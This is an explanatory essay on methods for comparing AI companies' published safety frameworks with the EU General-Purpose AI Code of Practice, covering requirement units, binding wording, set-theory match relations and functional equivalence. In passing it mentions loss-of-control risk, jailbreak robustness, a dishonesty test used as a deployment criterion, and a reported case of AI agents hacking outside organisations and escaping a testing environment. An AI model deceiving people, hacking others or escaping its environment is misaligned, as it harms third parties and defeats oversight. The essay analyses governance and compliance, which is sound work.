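# Methods for comparing AI developers' safety frameworks with the EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI

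## The Code, the developers' frameworks and the idea of a crosswalk

The companies that build the most capable AI models publish policies, called safety frameworks, on how they test those models for severe risks, such as help with making biological weapons, and what they will do if they find something dangerous. The Safety and Security chapter of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (here "the Code") covers the same subject. Companies can sign the Code to show that they meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. To see how much of the Code a company's framework covers, analysts link the corresponding passages of the two texts in a table called a crosswalk. Some of this work is clerical, but many rows require judgement about what the Code requires and whether the company's wording is enough.

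### Safety frameworks

The evaluation group METR proposed the idea of a safety framework in 2023, and the first company policy followed that September. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish one, and four more joined them later. By December 2025, METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) listed twelve published policies. Most of them centre on capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a model would pose a severe risk unless the company adds protection. This protection includes security for the model's weights (the trained numbers, which a thief could use to run a copy of the model) and safeguards against misuse once the model is in use. Many policies also contain conditions for halting deployment or development, rules on how thoroughly and how often to test, some form of oversight, and a procedure for revising the policy.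 METR found that all twelve include safeguards for deployment, but only nine set capability thresholds and only seven commit to drawing out a model's full abilities during testing.

### The Safety and Security chapter

Independent experts drafted the Code, and the Commission published it on 10 July 2025. Its chapters on transparency and copyright are for every provider of a general-purpose AI model. The third chapter, Safety and Security, concerns only the few providers whose models carry what the AI Act calls systemic risk. The Act presumes such risk in any model trained with more than 10^25 floating point operations, a measure of total computation. The experts who led the drafting assumed that the chapter would cover about five to fifteen companies, and warned that hundreds of models might soon exceed the computing threshold.

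The chapter's text, which the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces in full, has two levels of obligation. A Commitment states a duty, and the numbered Measures under it set out how to fulfil that duty. There are ten Commitments and 32 Measures. Signatories commit to the following:

1. They adopt a Safety and Security Framework, put it into practice and keep it up to date.
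2. They identify the systemic risks that stem from a model and write scenarios in which each could come about.
3. They analyse each of those risks, using evaluations of the model, outside research, risk modelling, estimates of probability and severity, and monitoring after release.
4. They set criteria for an acceptable risk and proceed with a model only if it meets them.
5. They put safety mitigations in place that stand up to deliberate attack, such as attempts to talk a model out of its refusals.
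6. They protect the model and the hardware it runs on against theft and unauthorised access.
7. They report on each model to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these providers, before the model goes on the market.
8. They assign responsibility for systemic risk inside the company, fund the people who hold it and promote a healthy risk culture.
9. They track serious incidents and report them, with a first report due within two to fifteen days depending on the harm.
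10. They keep records and, where managing the risks makes it necessary, publish summaries of their Framework and Model Reports.

The Commitments vary widely in size (the fifth has one Measure and the seventh has seven), and much of the substance is in four appendices. Appendix 1 covers kinds and sources of risk. Appendix 2 sets out when a provider may skip some of the work because a new model is no more dangerous than one already assessed. Appendix 3 gives standards for evaluations, and Appendix 4 lists security measures down to the strength of encryption. An analyst who read only the Measures would miss, for instance, the requirement in Appendix 3 that providers normally bring in independent outside evaluators.

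Commitments 2 to 6 form a loop. The company identifies the risks, analyses each one and decides whether each, and all of them together, are acceptable. That decision has to include a safety margin for errors, such as an evaluation that underestimates what the model can do. If the risks are acceptable, the company may go ahead. Otherwise, it adds mitigations, or restricts or withholds the model, and starts again from identification. It has to complete the loop at least once before a model reaches the market. It repeats the loop when something undermines its earlier justification for accepting the risks and, for its most capable models, usually every six months. In between, it runs lighter evaluations at trigger points set in its Framework, such as a given amount of training computation.

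Four risks go through this loop in every case. The Code calls them specified systemic risks:

- CBRN: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents.
- Loss of control: people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.
- Cyber offence: help with large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks.
- Harmful manipulation: the strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour, aimed at large populations or at people who take high-stakes decisions.

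Signatories also have to look for other risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. They must use systemic risk tiers (measurable levels defined by what a model can do) as acceptance criteria for the four specified risks, but may use another kind of criterion for any other risk that tiers do not suit.

A crosswalk will go wrong if it confuses the two documents the Code requires, the Framework and the Model Report. The Framework, under Commitment 1, describes the company's general approach: its processes, its tiers, the mitigations each tier would require, who is responsible, and estimates of when its models will pass the highest tier reached so far. The Model Report, under Commitment 7, shows how the company applied that approach to a particular model. It must justify in detail why the risks are acceptable and include the relevant evaluation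 results, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each evaluation. Because test results belong in the Model Report, their absence from a Framework is not an omission.

The AI Office receives the Framework unredacted within five business days of its internal approval. It normally receives the Model Report by the day the model goes on the market, with redactions only where national security law requires them. Companies need only publish summaries of the two documents, and only insofar as publication is necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risk. They may leave out anything that would weaken their safeguards or expose sensitive commercial information.

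### What signing means in law

Signing the Code is voluntary, but Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate those models, assess and mitigate the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The European Commission and the AI Board have confirmed that the Code is an adequate way to demonstrate compliance, according to the Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). A provider that does not sign must still comply with Article 55 and show by other means that it does, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*.

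The Commission's page lists 21 signatories, among them Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, and notes that xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Providers that neither have nor plan a model with systemic risk can leave this chapter out, and the list does not show which of the smaller firms did so. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that Meta declined to sign.

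Seven of the twelve companies with published policies on METR's list also appear as signatories on the Commission's page. The other five are Magic, Naver, Meta, G42 and NVIDIA. Mistral AI signed the Code but had no policy on METR's list. An analyst can still compare Meta's policy with the Code, but a missing passage does not suggest that Meta broke a commitment, since it never undertook to follow the Code.

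The duties applied for a year before they could be enforced. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to request information, demand access to a model for evaluation, require mitigations, issue fines, and make a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The Commission says it prefers to start with technical compliance dialogues, and it keeps its formal powers for cases where these are not enough. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office first used the mildest of these powers on 24 August, when it sent formal requests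 for information, with additional questions about Article 55 for providers of models with systemic risk.

### Crosswalks, and three things they resemble

A crosswalk links passages of one document to the corresponding requirements of another. When the Code is the reference, each of its requirements gets a row, even if nothing in the company's policy corresponds to it. METR's *Common Elements* comes close to such a crosswalk. Under capability thresholds, METR prints excerpts from nine companies' policies and then the text of the Code's Measure 4.1. But METR based its headings on what the policies have in common, and it leaves readers to decide whether an excerpt satisfies the Measure.

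On 28 May 2026, OpenAI announced its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which is meant to explain how its practices align with the Code and with a Californian law (OpenAI, 2026). The framework covers all four specified risks by name. The example row below compares it with one part of Measure 4.1, the duty to define tiers, for harmful manipulation.

| Requirement in the Code | Passage in OpenAI's framework | Result |
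|---|---|---|
| Measure 4.1, point (1)(a), for harmful manipulation: measurable tiers based on capabilities, at least one of them not yet reached | Section 2.4: the approach "remains exploratory due to its nascency"; monitoring after release may suit the risk better than evaluations before it | OpenAI names the risk but sets no tier. No match. |

The same section of OpenAI's framework has three tiers each for cyber offence, CBRN and loss of control, but none for manipulation. METR interpreted the requirement in the same way in its *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a model document for developers. Under harmful manipulation, METR left a note that a measurable tier belongs there. METR wrote the draft mainly from the Code's text, but warned that it might not fully adhere to the Code.

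A gap analysis lists only what is missing. It would keep one line from the row above, "no tier for harmful manipulation", and drop the rows on cyber offence and CBRN. This is useful to a company lawyer who has a policy to repair, but less useful to an outsider, who cannot check the matches that the analyst accepted.

In a quality rating, the rater judges a policy against their own standard, as SaferAI and the Future of Life Institute do when they score developers. For example, OpenAI's top tier for cyber offence includes a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems with no human help, and a rater may well think this threshold for the strictest safeguards is too high. An analyst preparing a crosswalk mainly has to check that the tier exists and is measurable. But because Measure 4.1 calls for "appropriate" tiers, the analyst also has to form some view of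 whether the tier is any good.

Only the authorities and the courts can make a legal finding of compliance, and they have evidence that someone writing a crosswalk lacks. OpenAI describes its *Frontier Governance Framework* as the public summary of a fuller Safety & Security Framework, and the AI Office is entitled to the full text. If that text has a tier for manipulation, the gap in the row above exists only in the public version. Even a real departure from Measure 4.1 would not settle whether OpenAI had broken the law, because a provider can satisfy Article 55 by means other than the Code.

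Legal interpretation also goes further than matching words. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) covers only Commitment 8, and most of it concerns a single Measure. It considers the ordinary meaning of the words, then the surrounding text and related law, then the purpose of the rule, and produces a detailed checklist for Measure 8.1 alone. Comparing policy texts cannot settle some disputes, because they depend on facts and on the scope of the Act itself. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that had hacked outside organisations, and that it was unclear whether the Act covers models that escape a testing environment.

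Even within its own limits, the row's result is open to argument. It is marked "no match" because the row covers one duty for one risk. If the analyst had used a single row for Measure 4.1 across all four risks, OpenAI's three sets of tiers would have counted in its favour, and the result would have been a partial match based on the same two texts.

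## Splitting the Code into requirements that can be checked

Before filling in a crosswalk, an analyst has to decide how much of the Code goes in each row. A requirement unit is the smallest piece that the analyst checks separately, and its size can change the result, as it did for OpenAI's tiers. The Code's own numbering gives little help because the Measures vary widely in scope. If each Measure had one row, Measure 1.4, which only requires giving the AI Office access to the Framework on time, would count as much as Measure 7.3, which covers evaluation results, sample outputs, safeguards, security and the company's plans for the next six months.

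### Three counts from one policy

Measure 4.1, on deciding whether risks are acceptable, splits into six units:

1. The company defines risk tiers in terms of what a model can do.
2. The tiers are measurable.
3. The model has not yet reached at least one of the tiers.
4. The company describes how it uses the tiers, or other criteria, to decide whether risks are acceptable.
5. It justifies why deciding in this way keeps the risks acceptable.
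6. It applies a safety margin.

It makes sense to separate two duties when a company could fulfil one and neglect the other. A cyber-offence tier in METR's example framework shows how this can happen with the first two units. The tier covers a model that could carry out damaging attacks by itself, at no more than the cost of hiring human experts. This describes a capability but not how to measure it, so METR adds a test in which the model must solve, with 50 per cent reliability, challenges that would take a median human expert eight hours. In a note to developers, METR warned that its example tiers do not always include such a measure.

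Suppose a company's policy has sound tiers for CBRN, cyber offence and loss of control, but none for harmful manipulation. In the policy, the company explains and justifies how it decides whether each of the four risks is acceptable (for manipulation, it relies on monitoring after release), but it sets no safety margin. The analyst counts the missing tiers against the company under units 1 to 3 and gives it credit for its explanations.

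| How the analyst splits Measure 4.1 | Units met | What fails |
|---|---|---|
| One unit | 0 of 1 | The whole Measure, because parts of it are missing |
| The six units above | 2 of 6 | Units 1, 2 and 3, because of manipulation; unit 6 |
| Units 1 to 3 for each of the four risks, units 4 to 6 once | 11 of 15 | Units 1, 2 and 3 for manipulation only; unit 6 |

The first count shows only whether the policy covers everything in Measure 4.1, which a company needs to know if it wants to claim full coverage. The count is useless for comparing companies, though, because one with no tiers and no explanations would also get 0 of 1.

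The count of 2 of 6 shows which kinds of content are incomplete, and it uses the same six rows for every company. But leaving out a single risk lowers a company's score too much. This company fails the same three tier units as a company with no tiers at all would.

The 15-unit count shows exactly where the gaps are, so it is the best of the three for tracking a policy across revisions. If the company added proper tiers for manipulation, its score would rise from 11 to 14 on this count and from 2 to 5 on the six-unit count. It would stay at zero on the single-unit count because the policy would still lack a safety margin.

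The longest list also distorts the score. A missing safety margin affects the decision on every risk, yet the company loses only one row for it and three for the missing manipulation tiers. If all six units were checked for each risk, the company would pass 17 of 24 rows, losing four for the margin. The Code does not specify which weighting is right, and averaging the rows does not solve the problem.

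The number of rows also depends on how many systemic risks a company identifies, because Measure 4.1 applies to each one. A company that searches more thoroughly and finds a fifth risk gets more rows and more chances to fail. An analyst can avoid this by checking only the four specified risks, but this leaves out any others the company identified. Either way, a figure such as "73 per cent of Measure 4.1" is hard to interpret unless the analyst publishes the list of units with it.

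### Which words bind

Much of the Code imposes no duty, so an analyst who treats every sentence as a requirement will report gaps that do not exist. The chapter's text, as the Future of Life Institute reproduces it, contains at least five kinds of provision that need different treatment.

| Kind of text | Example | What the analyst does |
|---|---|---|
| Duty | Measure 3.4: estimate the probability and severity of harm | Checks it for every company |
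| List of examples | Measure 5.1: eight kinds of safety mitigation, such as filtering training data | Gives the items no rows of their own |
| Conditional duty | Commitment 6: protect the model, unless a more capable one is free to download | Finds out first whether the condition holds |
| Permitted alternative | Measure 6.2: replace a listed security technique with another that achieves the same objective | Checks the objective, not the technique |
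| Relief for small firms | Commitment 7: give less detail in the Model Report | Finds out the firm's size first |

A provision's wording usually shows what kind it is. "Signatories will" introduces a duty, while "such as" and "e.g." introduce illustrations. Under the Glossary, whatever follows "including" is a required minimum, not an illustration. Measure 5.1 requires safety mitigations to be appropriate, "including sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", and gives fine-tuning attacks and jailbreaking as examples of that pressure. Robustness therefore needs a row, but a policy does not miss a requirement merely by not mentioning jailbreaking.

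Some lists of examples have a limited legal effect. Measure 3.5 lists eleven methods for monitoring a model after release, including user feedback and bug bounties (rewards for reporting flaws). Companies must take the list into account, but they do not have to use any particular method. An analyst can reasonably check whether a company considered the methods, but the absence of a bug bounty is not a gap.

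The exemption in Commitment 6 needs more care because it applies to individual models, not to companies. One framework may cover both a leading model and an older one that is less capable than a freely downloadable model. Whether a model is exempt can also change as better downloadable models appear, even if the framework stays the same.

The condition is also easy to misstate. A model is exempt if even one downloadable model is more capable, so the duty covers only models that no downloadable model surpasses. METR's example framework requires robust security for models whose capabilities are "not inferior to those of at least one model" that is free to download. METR presumably meant the same condition, but its wording could also cover any model that at least matches the weakest downloadable one, which would be nearly all models.

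Where the Code permits alternatives, an analyst may mistakenly check for the listed technique instead of the objective. Appendix 4 sets out 25 security objectives and pairs each with one or more techniques. For example, it pairs reducing the risk of social engineering (tricking staff into giving access) with email filtering. A company that achieves the objective in another way has still met Measure 6.2. It must justify the substitute in its Model Report, so a reader of the public framework may see only that the listed technique is missing.

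The reliefs for small firms also vary. A small firm may assign risk oversight to one board member instead of a committee, which changes what the analyst should look for. The AI Office may help small firms with external evaluation, but they must still arrange the evaluation.

### Which document should contain the text

The analyst also has to note where a company should address each unit. Measure 1.1 lists what the Framework must contain, including the tiers, the people responsible, the reasons for choosing each trigger point, any process through which governments or other outsiders influence decisions to proceed, and the procedure for updating the Framework.

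These items clearly belong in a comparison of frameworks. The same Measure also requires a "high-level description" of the company's processes and measures "for systemic risk assessment and mitigation", and analysts can disagree about how much of the Code this more general requirement covers.

METR had to decide this for its example framework. The November 2025 version has a key that marks which text derives from Measure 1.1 and which comes from other sources, such as Californian law or best practice. METR took the general sentence to cover Commitments 2 to 6, because Commitments 2 to 4 cover assessment and 5 and 6 cover mitigation. It therefore treated the processes for Commitments 7 to 10 as additions that the sentence does not require.

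But the Glossary defines systemic risk mitigations more widely, adding "governance mitigations", which it places in Commitments 1 and 7 to 10. Under that definition, a Framework should also describe, at a high level, how the company reports on its models, handles serious incidents and keeps records. The Framework must cover Commitment 8 either way, because Measure 1.1 separately requires a description of who is responsible. The disagreement therefore concerns Commitments 7, 9 and 10, which contain 13 of the chapter's 32 Measures.

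The wider reading fits the Glossary better, because defined terms in the chapter have their Glossary meaning. Measure 1.2 gives some support to METR's reading, because the mitigation step of the full risk process refers only to Commitments 5 and 6. Either reading is defensible, but an analyst has to apply the same one to every company.

The safety margin in Measure 4.1 belongs partly in the Framework and partly in the Model Report. Measure 4.1 expressly places the tiers and their justification in the Framework. The margin comes later in the Measure, as something the company applies when judging a model's risks, and Measure 7.2 places its details in the Model Report. Under the Glossary, that judgement is part of risk assessment, so the Framework should still outline how the company allows for error, but it doesn't need to include the calculation. An analyst who assigned the margin entirely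 to the Model Report would score the invented policy at 2 of 5 or 11 of 14.

Some material may never become public. Under Measure 10.1, companies keep a detailed description of each model's architecture and track the key decisions in their risk management, so they can show both to the AI Office on request. Serious incident reports go to the AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities. An outsider can check at most whether a company describes a process for meeting these requirements. If the records are not public, the row should be marked "not visible" instead of "missing".

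### Terms without a fixed standard

Whether a developer meets a duty can depend on a word like "appropriate", even when the duty is clear and in the right document. The Glossary defines "appropriate" as suitable and necessary for assessing or mitigating systemic risk, whether through best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative. An analyst can use this definition to establish what a measure has to achieve, but not which specific measures qualify.

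"Best practice" and "state of the art" are different standards. Best practice is what providers of these models accept as the best way to assess and mitigate risk at a given time. The state of the art is the forefront of research, governance and technology, which the Glossary places beyond best practice. Measure 3.2 requires evaluations to be at least state of the art, and Measure 3.3 requires the same of risk modelling. A company could therefore match its competitors and still fall short of these measures.

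The Code does not settle who decides what the forefront is. The Future Society's *Determining the State of the Art in General-Purpose AI Risk Management* (2026) argues that the companies' own acceptance cannot be enough, because that is already the definition of best practice. Outside experts would have to validate a method, for instance through peer review or by reproducing its results. The memo proposes three tests:

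- Availability: companies can feasibly adopt the method, even if its inventors withhold some details for security reasons.
- Proportionality: the method strikes the best balance between effectiveness and burden, with more demanding methods justified where the risk is high or uncertain.
- Verifiability: people outside the company can scrutinise the claims made for it.

These tests would make disagreements easier to follow, but two analysts could still reach different answers on the second. The Future Society also wants the AI Office to issue guidance and keep a register of methods currently considered state of the art. Analysts could then look up much of what is now a matter of opinion.

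GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, published in October 2026, describes companies as having considerable discretion in how they evaluate biological risks and report them to the AI Office. Their methods, baselines and formats differ, so their results are hard to compare. The paper recommends, among other things, tying each capability threshold to a named response and using a standard format to report how much a model helps with biological tasks. Both would be easier to check than the Code's general wording. But they don't belong in a crosswalk as requirements, because GovAI offers them as ways to meet the Code, and some of its recommendations depend on new guidance or a revised Code.

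Martino Lena (2026) argues in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims* that the AI Office is enforcing against definitions that are hard to compare and that it has little power over. She proposes a public taxonomy that would record the choices companies make, such as what they mean by "safe" and when they stop testing, without prescribing any of them. An analyst can do something similar on a small scale by recording each company's own definition next to the unit.

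Splitting such a duty in two also helps. For Measure 3.2, the first unit would be whether the company commits to evaluations in the relevant modalities (text, images and so on), which an analyst can usually answer from the policy. The second would be whether those evaluations are state of the art. This is a judgement that needs a date and a stated benchmark, because a method that is state of the art in 2025 may be ordinary by 2027.

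The analyst should look for a benchmark in the Code itself before bringing in an outside one. Appendix 3 gives 20 business days as an appropriate minimum for most evaluations. The Glossary describes the non-state attackers that a company must plan for as roughly ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation. If a policy promises protection against "sophisticated attackers" without defining them, the analyst cannot tell whether it meets that standard.

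### Turning Measure 8.1 into a checklist

One of the chapter's recitals calls for interpreting every Commitment and Measure in light of its purpose, which is to assess and mitigate systemic risk. The study of Commitment 8 that the European Commission published on 28 October 2026 weighs purpose alongside wording and context, which lawyers call teleological, literal and systematic interpretation. The study also applies the general EU law principles of proportionality, under which a duty should go no further than its aim requires, and *effet utile*, under which an interpreter should prefer a reading that gives the rule practical effect.

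The study gives Measure 8.1 the most space because it most needs clarification. After the legal analysis, the study compares all three Measures in Commitment 8 with best practice in other safety-critical industries, and it bases its recommendations and checklist on both. The checklist makes Measure 8.1 much easier to check. But because the checklist draws on industry practice as well as law, a company that misses an item may still have met its duties.

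Measure 8.1 has a structure that makes this distinction important. It first requires the company to define four responsibilities:

- overseeing how the company manages systemic risk;
- owning the risks, which means managing them day to day;
- supporting and monitoring that work;
- giving the board, or another suitable independent body, assurance that the work is adequate.

The company has to allocate these responsibilities across its levels in a way that suits its structure. The Measure describes a specific arrangement, with one condition for each responsibility. If a company meets all four conditions, as appropriate for its risks, it is presumed to have fulfilled the Measure. A company with a different arrangement does not get this presumption, but it may still fulfil the duty. An analyst should therefore check the four conditions first and, if the company does not meet all of them, assess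 whether its arrangement still fulfils the duty.

Suppose that a large company's head of research also monitors its systemic risk. Read literally, the duty may be met, since it does not forbid one person from holding both roles. But the relevant condition in the surrounding text bars the executive who monitors risk from also running research or product development that may create it, so the company loses the presumption of compliance. Purpose and *effet utile* also support a stricter reading, because monitoring achieves little if people monitor themselves. An analyst could reasonably mark the unit as unmet unless the policy provides some other independent check. The result could be different for a small firm, because its version of the condition does not contain the ban.

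### What a paraphrase can lose

Analysts often shorten the Code to make a table readable. The Future of Life Institute, for example, paraphrased the Code's Measures in a table that lists them beside the policies of eight AI companies. Much of its paraphrase of Measure 8.1 comes from the conditions under which the Measure is presumed to be fulfilled. The table's row on monitoring differs from the Code in five ways.

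| | The Code | The paraphrase |
|---|---|---|
| Force | One of four conditions for the presumption | A duty: signatories "will designate" someone |
| Who | A member of the management body in its executive function | A member of the management body |
| Independence | The person must not also run core business that may create systemic risk | Not mentioned |
| Small firms | A lighter version | Not mentioned |
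| Tasks | Include conducting risk assessments | Include risk assessments "and mitigations" |

The paraphrase is stricter than the Code because it makes an optional arrangement compulsory, so a company that organises its monitoring differently appears to have broken a rule. It is also looser. A non-executive board member would satisfy the paraphrase but not the Code's condition, because a management body includes people who only supervise. The head of research in the example above would also satisfy the paraphrase but not the Code's condition.

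These differences affect how a reader would judge real companies. For Anthropic's May 2025 policy, the table lists the Responsible Scaling Officer, whose job is to reduce catastrophic risk, mainly by ensuring that the policy works. To apply the Code's condition, an analyst would also have to find out whether that officer runs research or products, but nothing in the row indicates that this needs checking.

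According to the table, xAI's August 2025 policy designates risk owners but no internal body to support and monitor risk management. This is a missed duty under the paraphrase, but under the Code's text it initially means only that xAI cannot rely on the presumption. The analyst then has to return to the general duty, which lists monitoring separately from ownership. There may well still be a gap, but the analyst would have to show that nobody has the monitoring role.

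The paraphrase of Measure 8.2 is too lenient. In the Code, companies "will ensure" that their management bodies oversee how resources are allocated to the people responsible for risk. In the table, those people "should" receive appropriate resources, and the management body's role is missing. An analyst can avoid errors like these by copying the Code's exact words into each row, with the paragraph and point number, and using the paraphrase only as a label.

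## What counts as a match between a policy clause and a Measure

Once each row contains the Code's exact words, the analyst puts a passage from a company's policy beside them and decides how the two relate. "Match" or "no match" is often too coarse, because a company may promise more than a Measure requires, only part of it, or part of it along with something not in the Code. Scarfone, Souppaya and Fagan (2024) name these possibilities in *Mapping Relationships Between Documentary Standards, Regulations, Frameworks, and Guidelines*, a guide from the US standards agency NIST for people who link cybersecurity and privacy documents to one another.

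### Five relations

The guide takes five relations from set theory. The table below illustrates them by comparing invented policy clauses with Measure 1.4, which requires giving the AI Office the unredacted Framework within five business days of approval.

| Relation of clause to Measure | Definition | Invented clause |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | Same content, though not necessarily the same wording | The AI Office gets the full Framework within five business days of approval. |
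| Subset | The Measure contains everything in the clause, and more | The AI Office gets the full Framework. (No deadline.) |
| Superset | The clause contains everything in the Measure, and more | The AI Office gets the full Framework within five business days, and the company publishes it too. |
| Intersecting | The two overlap, but each has content the other lacks | The AI Office and a British regulator get a redacted copy within five business days. |
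| Not related | No overlap | The company trains its staff in information security every year. |

A clause that is equal to a Measure or a superset of it is a full match. Subset and intersecting clauses are partial matches. A company can fix a subset clause by adding the missing text. With an intersecting clause, the analyst also has to check whether the extra content undermines the part that matches.

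The labels describe the clause relative to the Measure, so "subset" and "superset" would swap if the comparison ran the other way. Scarfone and colleagues suggest looking at pairs in both directions even for a one-way mapping, because this can reveal relationships that the mapper missed. Starting from the Code shows which duties a policy leaves out, while starting from the policy shows which promises have no counterpart in the Code. One such promise, listed by the Future of Life Institute, is Anthropic's promise to notify the US government when a model needs more than a certain level of protection.

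Set theory mapping is one of four ready-made styles in the guide. The others are:

- Concept crosswalk: the mapper records only that two passages are related. A crosswalk in this narrow sense has no column for how well they match.
- Supportive mapping: the mapper records how one passage helps to achieve another. It may be one way of doing so among several, a necessary part, or something that has to come first. This style also has a label for passages that contradict each other, "contrary".
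- Structural mapping: the mapper records which items belong under which, as Measure 4.2 belongs under Commitment 4.

Mappers can also design their own style if none of these fits. Under the guide, mappers using any style should first write down who will use the mapping and why, what kinds of content it links, in which direction, and how exhaustive it will be.

The guide recommends set theory for comparing documents whose passages are mostly equal to or contained in one another, with only a few that partly overlap. Safety policies fit this description badly. Anthropic's and OpenAI's policies from spring 2025 predate the final Code, and neither follows its structure. Many rows will therefore be labelled "intersecting", which records that two passages overlap but not how. The analyst has to explain the overlap in words, and this explanation is often the most informative part of the row.

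The guide describes an approach developed for cybersecurity and privacy but expected to work for other kinds of information. Secure Controls Framework's *Set Theory Relationship Mapping (STRM) EU AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)* (2026) applies it to the AI Act, not to the Code. It links articles of the Act to a catalogue of organisational controls and scores the strength of each link out of 10. Its labels are also open to argument. Article 4 requires companies to take measures so that their staff know enough about AI. The mapping labels this as equal to a control under which an organisation defines, assesses and documents proficiency requirements, and gives the link a strength of 10, although an organisation could do all of that without training anyone.

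### Words, meaning and function

Two people can choose different relations for the same pair because they are comparing different things. Scarfone and colleagues therefore ask the mapper to record a rationale: "syntactic" for comparing the wording, "semantic" for comparing the meaning, or "functional" for comparing the results of carrying out the two texts.

For example, two requirements on managing identities and credentials are identical except for the order of a few words and that one covers "users" and the other "individuals". The requirements intersect when compared by wording. When compared by meaning, they are equal if "users" and "individuals" refer to the same people in both documents, but the first is a subset of the second if users are only some of the individuals.

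Most rows in a comparison with the Code are best matched by meaning. Matching by wording would penalise a company for paraphrasing and reward one that had copied the Code without thinking about it. Matching by function is closer to the Code's purpose, but the analyst has to know what would happen if the company followed its policy.

### Similar text that falls short

A passage can share most of its vocabulary with a Measure and still not match it, because the two can differ in scope, force, trigger or actor. These four differences are worth checking for in every row. The examples below come from *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), in which SaferAI scored twelve policies.

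Google DeepMind's September 2025 policy uses the term "risk acceptance criteria", as does Measure 4.1 of the Code, but its scope is narrower. Measure 4.1 always requires acceptance criteria for loss of control. DeepMind does not apply its criteria to its thresholds for misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developers did not intend), because it considers those thresholds exploratory.

One verb can change how binding a commitment is. In version 2.0 of its policy, DeepMind wrote that it "will" update a model's safety case, the structured argument that the model is safe enough. In version 3.0, the safety case "may be updated if deemed necessary". The Code requires companies to keep the corresponding justification in the Model Report up to date. Version 3.0 and the Code describe nearly the same action, but a company that never updated a safety case could still say it had followed version 3.0.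 Stelling and colleagues score such discretionary language lower than a firm promise. Set relations don't describe this difference well, so an analyst who uses them instead of scores should call the clause a subset at most and quote the verb.

Meta's policy has a different trigger from the Code's tiers, which depend on what the model itself can do. A model reaches Meta's threshold only if it would "uniquely enable" someone to carry out a catastrophic scenario. If a competitor's model already gives the same help, Meta's model does not reach the threshold, however severe the harm. One more model may add little risk when the same help is already available, and the Code is concerned with risks "stemming from the model". That is a reason to consider other models when estimating a risk, but it does not make the two triggers equivalent.

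Where the Code specifies who must act, a match depends partly on who acts under the company's framework. G42, a company based in the United Arab Emirates, has a Frontier AI Governance Board that sounds like the oversight body described in Measure 8.1. Its members are the company's chief responsible AI officer, head of responsible AI, head of technology risk and general counsel. For oversight, the Measure calls for a committee of the management body in its supervisory function, or another suitable independent body. G42's board is probably neither, because its four members are executives who manage risk themselves. For Measure 4.2, by contrast, it does not matter who in the company makes the decision.

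### Other means to the same result

A company may also claim functional equivalence, arguing that it does something quite different from what a Measure describes but gets an equally good result. The Code's sixth recital gives this argument some support. Under that recital, if a company can demonstrate equal or superior safety outcomes by other, more efficient means, its innovation should count as advancing the state of the art and merit consideration for wider adoption.

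The recital does not establish that such a company has fulfilled the Measure it departed from, and the company must still demonstrate the outcome. The recital's effect is probably greatest where a Measure already leaves the method open, for instance by requiring something "appropriate" or "state of the art". Companies do not need the recital to substitute other security techniques, because Measure 6.2 already allows this.

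Functional equivalence is worth taking seriously because crediting only the methods that the Code names gives companies an incentive to copy its phrases and no incentive to report a better idea. Stelling and colleagues allow for alternatives in their scheme. For example, a company that does not run robust evaluations itself can still get full marks if it has third parties run them.

That substitution is easy to accept because both routes produce a robust evaluation. It is much harder to judge from a policy whether two safeguards reduce risk equally. Suppose a company offers a dangerous model only to vetted customers instead of making it resistant to jailbreaks. This might work as well as a robust model, or better, if the customers are ten well-known laboratories, but probably not if there are thousands of customers and the vetting is light. The policy would have to report how often the vetting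 fails, and companies rarely publish such figures. SaferAI's study found that none of the twelve companies had shown in its policy that its safeguards against misuse were sufficient even for its own thresholds.

Agreement in vocabulary can hide the same problem. xAI's Risk Management Framework (2025) sets a "risk acceptance criterion" for loss of control, under which a model may be deployed if it is dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a test of whether models lie under pressure. This has the form the Code asks for, a measurable criterion for acceptable risk. The LessWrong post *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* objects that MASK has almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment. If that is right, a model could pass the test and be no less dangerous. xAI's framework argues that deception may raise the risk of losing control, but does not explain why a dishonesty rate just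 under one half would be acceptable.

An analyst can rule out functional equivalence from the text alone more easily than establish it. If a policy permits a release that the Code forbids, the results will differ whenever the company uses that permission, and the analyst doesn't need test data to see this. But showing that two safeguards work equally well requires evidence of how they perform. A sensible entry for a claimed equivalent therefore records how the clause and the Measure relate in meaning, marks the functional relation as unresolved, and lists the evidence that would resolve it.

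### Measure 4.2 in five policies

Measure 4.2 is short enough to compare with several policies at once. Its opening rule lets a company proceed with developing, marketing or using a model only if the company has determined under Measure 4.1 that the systemic risks are acceptable. A second paragraph covers what the company must do if the risks are unacceptable or can be expected to become so soon.

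The Future of Life Institute's table of eight companies has a row on this, called "Decision Making". The Institute found no public framework for three of them (DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud). In its paraphrase of the rule, companies "base" their decisions on whether the risks are acceptable. This is looser than the Code, because a company can base a decision on risk and still let another consideration outweigh it.

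The labels below show how each company's entry compares in meaning with the Code's own opening rule. Each comparison starts from the policy and looks for a match in the Code. The labels do not cover who makes the decision, which belongs under Commitment 8.

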